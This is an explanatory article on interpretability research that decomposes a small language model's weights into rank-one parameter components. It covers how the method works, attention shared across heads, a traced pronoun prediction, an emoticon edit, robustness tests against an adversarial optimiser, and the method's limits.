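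These experiments show that a direction in the dense model's activation space affects which quotation mark it outputs, but not that the dense model goes through the same steps as the sparse one. Training also pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, so the match is weaker evidence about sparse and dense models trained separately.

The mistake with long lists is more informative. Gao and colleagues discovered it by studying a sparse model, then found that dense models of similar ability make it too. This suggests that the dense models also average over the text, though other methods of counting brackets might fail on long lists. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly.

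An algorithm found in a sparse model may therefore be a good guess at what a dense model does, and researchers can test the guess by using it to predict the dense model's mistakes. The readable weights do not carry over in the same way. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a reliable rule for fewer than 2% of the weights in the dense models they tested, and some of the apparent successes depended on which sample of text they used. More encouragingly, Arora and colleagues found that dense models have sparse circuits of neurons, but this finding concerns which neurons matter for a behaviour and leaves open whether the individual weights between them have their own meanings.

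## A small language model decomposed into parts of its weights

In an ordinary dense model, groups of weights may be easier to describe than single weights, even if each group is spread over many units and layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue, and proposes that a single vector in weight space holds this knowledge. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while removing the vector should make no difference on other inputs.

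They call such vectors parameter components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the method to decompose a small language model.

### Why split up the weights?

Most methods for taking networks apart, including sparse autoencoders, start from activations. Goodfire, the company that led the 2026 work, compares activations to a model's thoughts and objects that reading the thoughts does not immediately explain the computations behind them. Activations are the results of those computations, which depend heavily on the weights.

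Some researchers try to capture a layer's computation by training a substitute, called a transcoder, to produce the layer's outputs from its inputs. A transcoder has many more hidden units than the original layer, but only a few are active at once, which makes it easier to interpret. However, it can also compute things that the original layer could not, so it may reach the same outputs by different steps. A large enough transcoder may also split one general feature into many narrow ones or, in the extreme case, memorise the training examples. A finding about a transcoder also doesn't show which of the original weights an engineer should change.

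Parameter components avoid the mismatch because any sum of them is a set of weights for the original architecture. A neuron-by-neuron description would also stay within the architecture. Braun and colleagues accept that it would be perfectly accurate, but think it would be too long and would use units with several meanings, a point Cammarata disputes in a later essay.

### How the method works

Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight table as a sum of tables called rank-one pieces. Each piece consists of two lists of numbers, v and u. It multiplies each incoming activation in x by the matching entry of v, adds up the products to get a number v·x, and adds that multiple of u to the output. Suppose v is (1, −1) and u is (0, 2). For the activations (3, 1), v·x is 2 and the piece contributes (0, 4). For (1, 1), v·x is 0 and the piece contributes nothing.

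The pieces have to meet four conditions:

1. They add up to the original weights. A leftover piece for each table holds any difference, and training keeps it small.
2. As few as possible matter on any input. A second network gives each piece a score g for each token, from 0 (we can remove the piece here) to 1 (we cannot).
3. Removing the pieces that do not matter, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
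4. Each piece is simple. A penalty on pieces that matter very often discourages training from merging two unrelated mechanisms into one piece.

For the third condition, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each piece by g + (1 − g)r, where g is the piece's score and r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with a score of 1 stays at full strength, while one with a score of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. They can't test every combination of r values, so during training they try random values and values chosen by an adversary, a procedure that adjusts r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible.

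The paper uses a counterexample to show why this condition is needed. For each training example, we could invent a component that produces the right output for that example by itself, and give it a score of 1 on that example and 0 on all others. We then add one more component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the invented components, and give it a score of 0 everywhere. The components add up to the original weights, and only one matters on each input. But they form a lookup table, which we could make without looking inside the network.

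For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 3, and its training inputs are 1 and 2. The invented components are 3 for the input 1, another 3 for the input 2, and −3 to bring the total back to 3. On the input 1, the first component alone gives the right output, 3. But if we remove the −3 and keep the other two components, the weight becomes 6 and the output is 6 instead of 3. The third condition therefore rules out this decomposition, but it allows a single component of 3 that matters on both inputs.

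### From toy networks to a language model

In the first version of the method, every component was as large as the whole network, which made the method impractical for all but toy networks. Braun and colleagues also had to choose in advance how many components would be active on average, and they estimated each component's importance from the slope of the output instead of by removing the component. Still, the method could find more components than a table of weights has rows or columns. In one toy network, five features passed through two units, and the method found a component for each feature. Standard ways of splitting a table, such as singular value decomposition, could have found only two components.

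*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced rank-one pieces, learned scores and random removal. It also corrected an earlier result about a toy network that computed 100 simple functions with 50 hidden units. The earlier method had split both the incoming and the outgoing weights into 100 components, roughly one for each function. With the new method, the incoming weights still split this way, but the outgoing weights acted as a single block used for every function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the earlier error, which was made with access to every weight in the network, to a poor choice of the number of active components.

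Random removal was too lenient a test for language models. When the 2026 group trained decompositions without an adversary, the decompositions held up under random removal, but an adversary could make their predictions worse than random guesses.

### About 200 pieces at a time

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and about 67 million parameters. They covered the 24 weight matrices inside the layers, which hold about 28 million weights, and left out the embedding. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. On average, 205 pieces matter at each token.

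The full set of pieces is not a shorter description than the weights. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the table, so 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. The description is shorter for a single token, where 205 pieces contain less than 3% as many numbers as the 24 tables.

The table gives the model's prediction loss with different pieces in use. The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it predicted equally well.

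| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftovers | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The important pieces alone therefore reproduce most of the model's ability to predict text, but they lose much of what it learned later in training.

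Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces with transcoders that replaced the hidden-unit layers. When they trained each method in its usual way, the pieces gave better predictions for a given number of active parts. This setup gave the pieces an advantage, because they were trained to match the model's final output while the transcoders were trained to match the activations in each layer. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, the pieces no longer did better. One set of transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the pieces.

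However, the transcoders did well only under the conditions in which they had been trained. Some had been trained on the original model's activations, and these raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations containing one another's errors. Others had been trained with those errors present, and did badly when they received the correct activations. The pieces raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement. This supports the worry about substitutes, because the performance of a faithful copy of a layer should not depend so much on how the other layers were replaced.

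### Attention shared between heads

Each attention layer in the model has six heads, and each head compares queries with keys separately. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but several heads may perform a function together. The decomposition can reveal this because a single piece of the query or key table can span all six heads.

The attention score for an earlier token is a sum of contributions from pairs of pieces, one from the query table and one from the key table. Each pair contributes

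(v_q·x) × s × (v_k·y),

where x and y are the activations at the current and the earlier token. The number s depends only on the two pieces, the head and the distance between the tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues could therefore calculate from the weights how strongly any two pieces interact at each distance. They needed activations only to find out whether the interaction usually raises or lowers the score.

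In the second layer, one pair interacts strongly at short distances in several heads. Its two pieces matter on 97% and 99.8% of tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece did not noticeably reduce this attention. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers tend to treat such a head as a unit. In this model, at least, attention to the previous token is spread across several heads.

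Another query piece is strongly active on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one of the key pieces it pairs with is active on "it". Suppose v_q·x is 5 at "is", v_k·y is 4 at "it", and s is 0.3. The pair then adds 6 to the attention score. If the earlier word is "he", v_k·y is close to 0 and the pair adds almost nothing. The query piece is active in both "it is" and "he is", but it usually matters only after words like "it" and "there". A label based on its activity alone would leave out this condition. The pair sometimes causes errors in which a verb attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

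### "The princess lost her crown"

Bushnaq and colleagues then traced a prediction through the whole model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the pieces fixed and trained new scores to find those that matter for this one prediction, again with an adversary. This left 150 pieces. They estimated from slopes how strongly each piece influenced the others, and described the two strongest routes to "her":

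1. At "princess", pieces in the first layer respond to words associated with women. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost", where another piece raises the score of "her".
2. At "lost", pieces in the first and third layers detect a verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

Removing the last piece on the first route made "his" the most likely word. This is good evidence that the route explains why the model ranks "her" above "his", though it does not explain why "her" ranks above every other word. The labels are also incomplete, because one piece that responds to female words is active in many scientific texts too.

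A second search, without the adversary, kept only six pieces, which follow almost exactly the same two routes. With everything else off, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, and they also produced "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". But when an adversary could vary the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. In the full model, other pieces make different words more likely, and still others have to counteract them.

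Drori found a similar problem with pruned circuits in weight-sparse models. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research that looks for small circuits by switching parts off, since few such studies use an adversary. Their own 150 pieces did far better, though the probability still fell to 0.443. They did not try to understand all 150.

Repeating the search with "The prince lost his crown" found 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence. The simpler search again found six pieces. Running the princess sentence with only those six made the model predict "his", which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless information about a woman overrides that default.

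### Changing a smile to a look of surprise

A correct description of a piece should let us predict what happens when we change it. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)". Several pieces in the third layer are active on the first character of an emoticon but barely on the same character elsewhere. They kept one piece's v but replaced its u with a list that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

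In the example with v = (1, −1), this would be like replacing u = (0, 2) with (5, 0). The activations (3, 1) would then produce (10, 0) instead of (0, 4), while (1, 1) would still produce nothing. Like the edits of single facts in GPT-2 XL, this edit changes only one direction in one table, but here the decomposition had already supplied the direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their hand edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight table. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. They said they picked this task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit is therefore a successful test of one label, but weak evidence that editing pieces by hand is a good way to change models.

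*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the same model and decomposition to guide further training. Results improved when the project trained only the one piece whose description mentioned nothing but German.

### What a stronger adversary can do

The decomposition is only partly robust. The table shows how much an adversary could change the model's predictions by altering only pieces that were supposed to be less than fully important. It measures the difference from the original predictions as KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities are identical.

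| Steps the adversary took | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave each of the 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, the divergence is much higher than that.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add noise to some quantity, half of them 0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels out, and removing any single piece hardly matters, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones shifts the total by 0.5. To make this kind of noise harder to exploit, they required the adversary to treat each piece the same way in all 128 texts of a batch. The figures in the table include this restriction, so noise peculiar to one text is unlikely to account for the worst of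 them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better decompositions are possible, but they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

A more basic gap is that the pieces' separate effects on a hidden unit's output don't always add up to their joint effect. The contributions of pieces in the same table add up, but each hidden unit then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. For example, if a unit replaces negative values with 0, and one piece contributes 2 and another −3, the unit outputs 2 with only the first piece, 0 with only the second, and 0 with both. Adding the separate outputs would wrongly give 2 for both pieces together. The units in this model use a smoother function, but the same problem arises.

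The routes to "her" show how strongly one piece influenced another in one sentence, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram. A rough measurement suggests that most pairs of pieces rarely have a strong effect on the same hidden units at the same time, so the interactions may be manageable. But some pieces interact with nearly all the others, and the second layer has so many interactions that Bushnaq and colleagues suspect something went wrong with its decomposition.

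According to the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would also struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer that the model uses on every token, because it separates mechanisms by finding inputs on which one matters and another does not.

### Which weights belong together?

O'Brien and Opie called the weights the source of a network's processing, but the pattern they found in a small colour network did not seem to be general. The language model supports their position better. Nobody trained it to be readable, yet Bushnaq and colleagues traced a prediction through groups of its weights and changed its behaviour by editing one group. An explanation can therefore consist of weights, in the sense that its parts add up to the network's weights and carry out some of the network's computation.

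The claim that the weights alone are enough to find such an explanation does much worse. We can split a weight table into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and which split is best depends on the inputs. Consider a table that passes on two activations unchanged. One split has a piece for each activation:

- (a, b) → (a, 0)
- (a, b) → (0, b)

Another has a piece for their average and a piece for half their difference:

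- (a, b) → ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2)
- (a, b) → ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

Both splits add up to the same table. If the activations are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split is better, because only one of its pieces matters each time. If they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second is better for the same reason. The same four weights would have different parts in the two cases, and we can't tell from the weights which case we are in.

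Bushnaq and colleagues therefore relied on data throughout. They trained the pieces on text, and the network that scores them needs the model's activations at all 24 tables. Going by its published dimensions, this scoring network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote each piece's label from up to 30 examples of text in which the piece mattered, along with statistics about the tokens involved.

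Even using the weights and the data together did not produce a single set of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each piece with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.28, on a scale where identical pieces score 1 and untrained ones scored about 0.01. They suspect there may be a range of equally good decompositions, much as the small XOR networks had many explanations. That would matter less if the different sets of pieces led to the same conclusions about the model's behaviour. One could check this by tracing the princess sentence in several decompositions and seeing whether the same two routes appear, and whether removing the corresponding pieces changes "her" to "his" each time.
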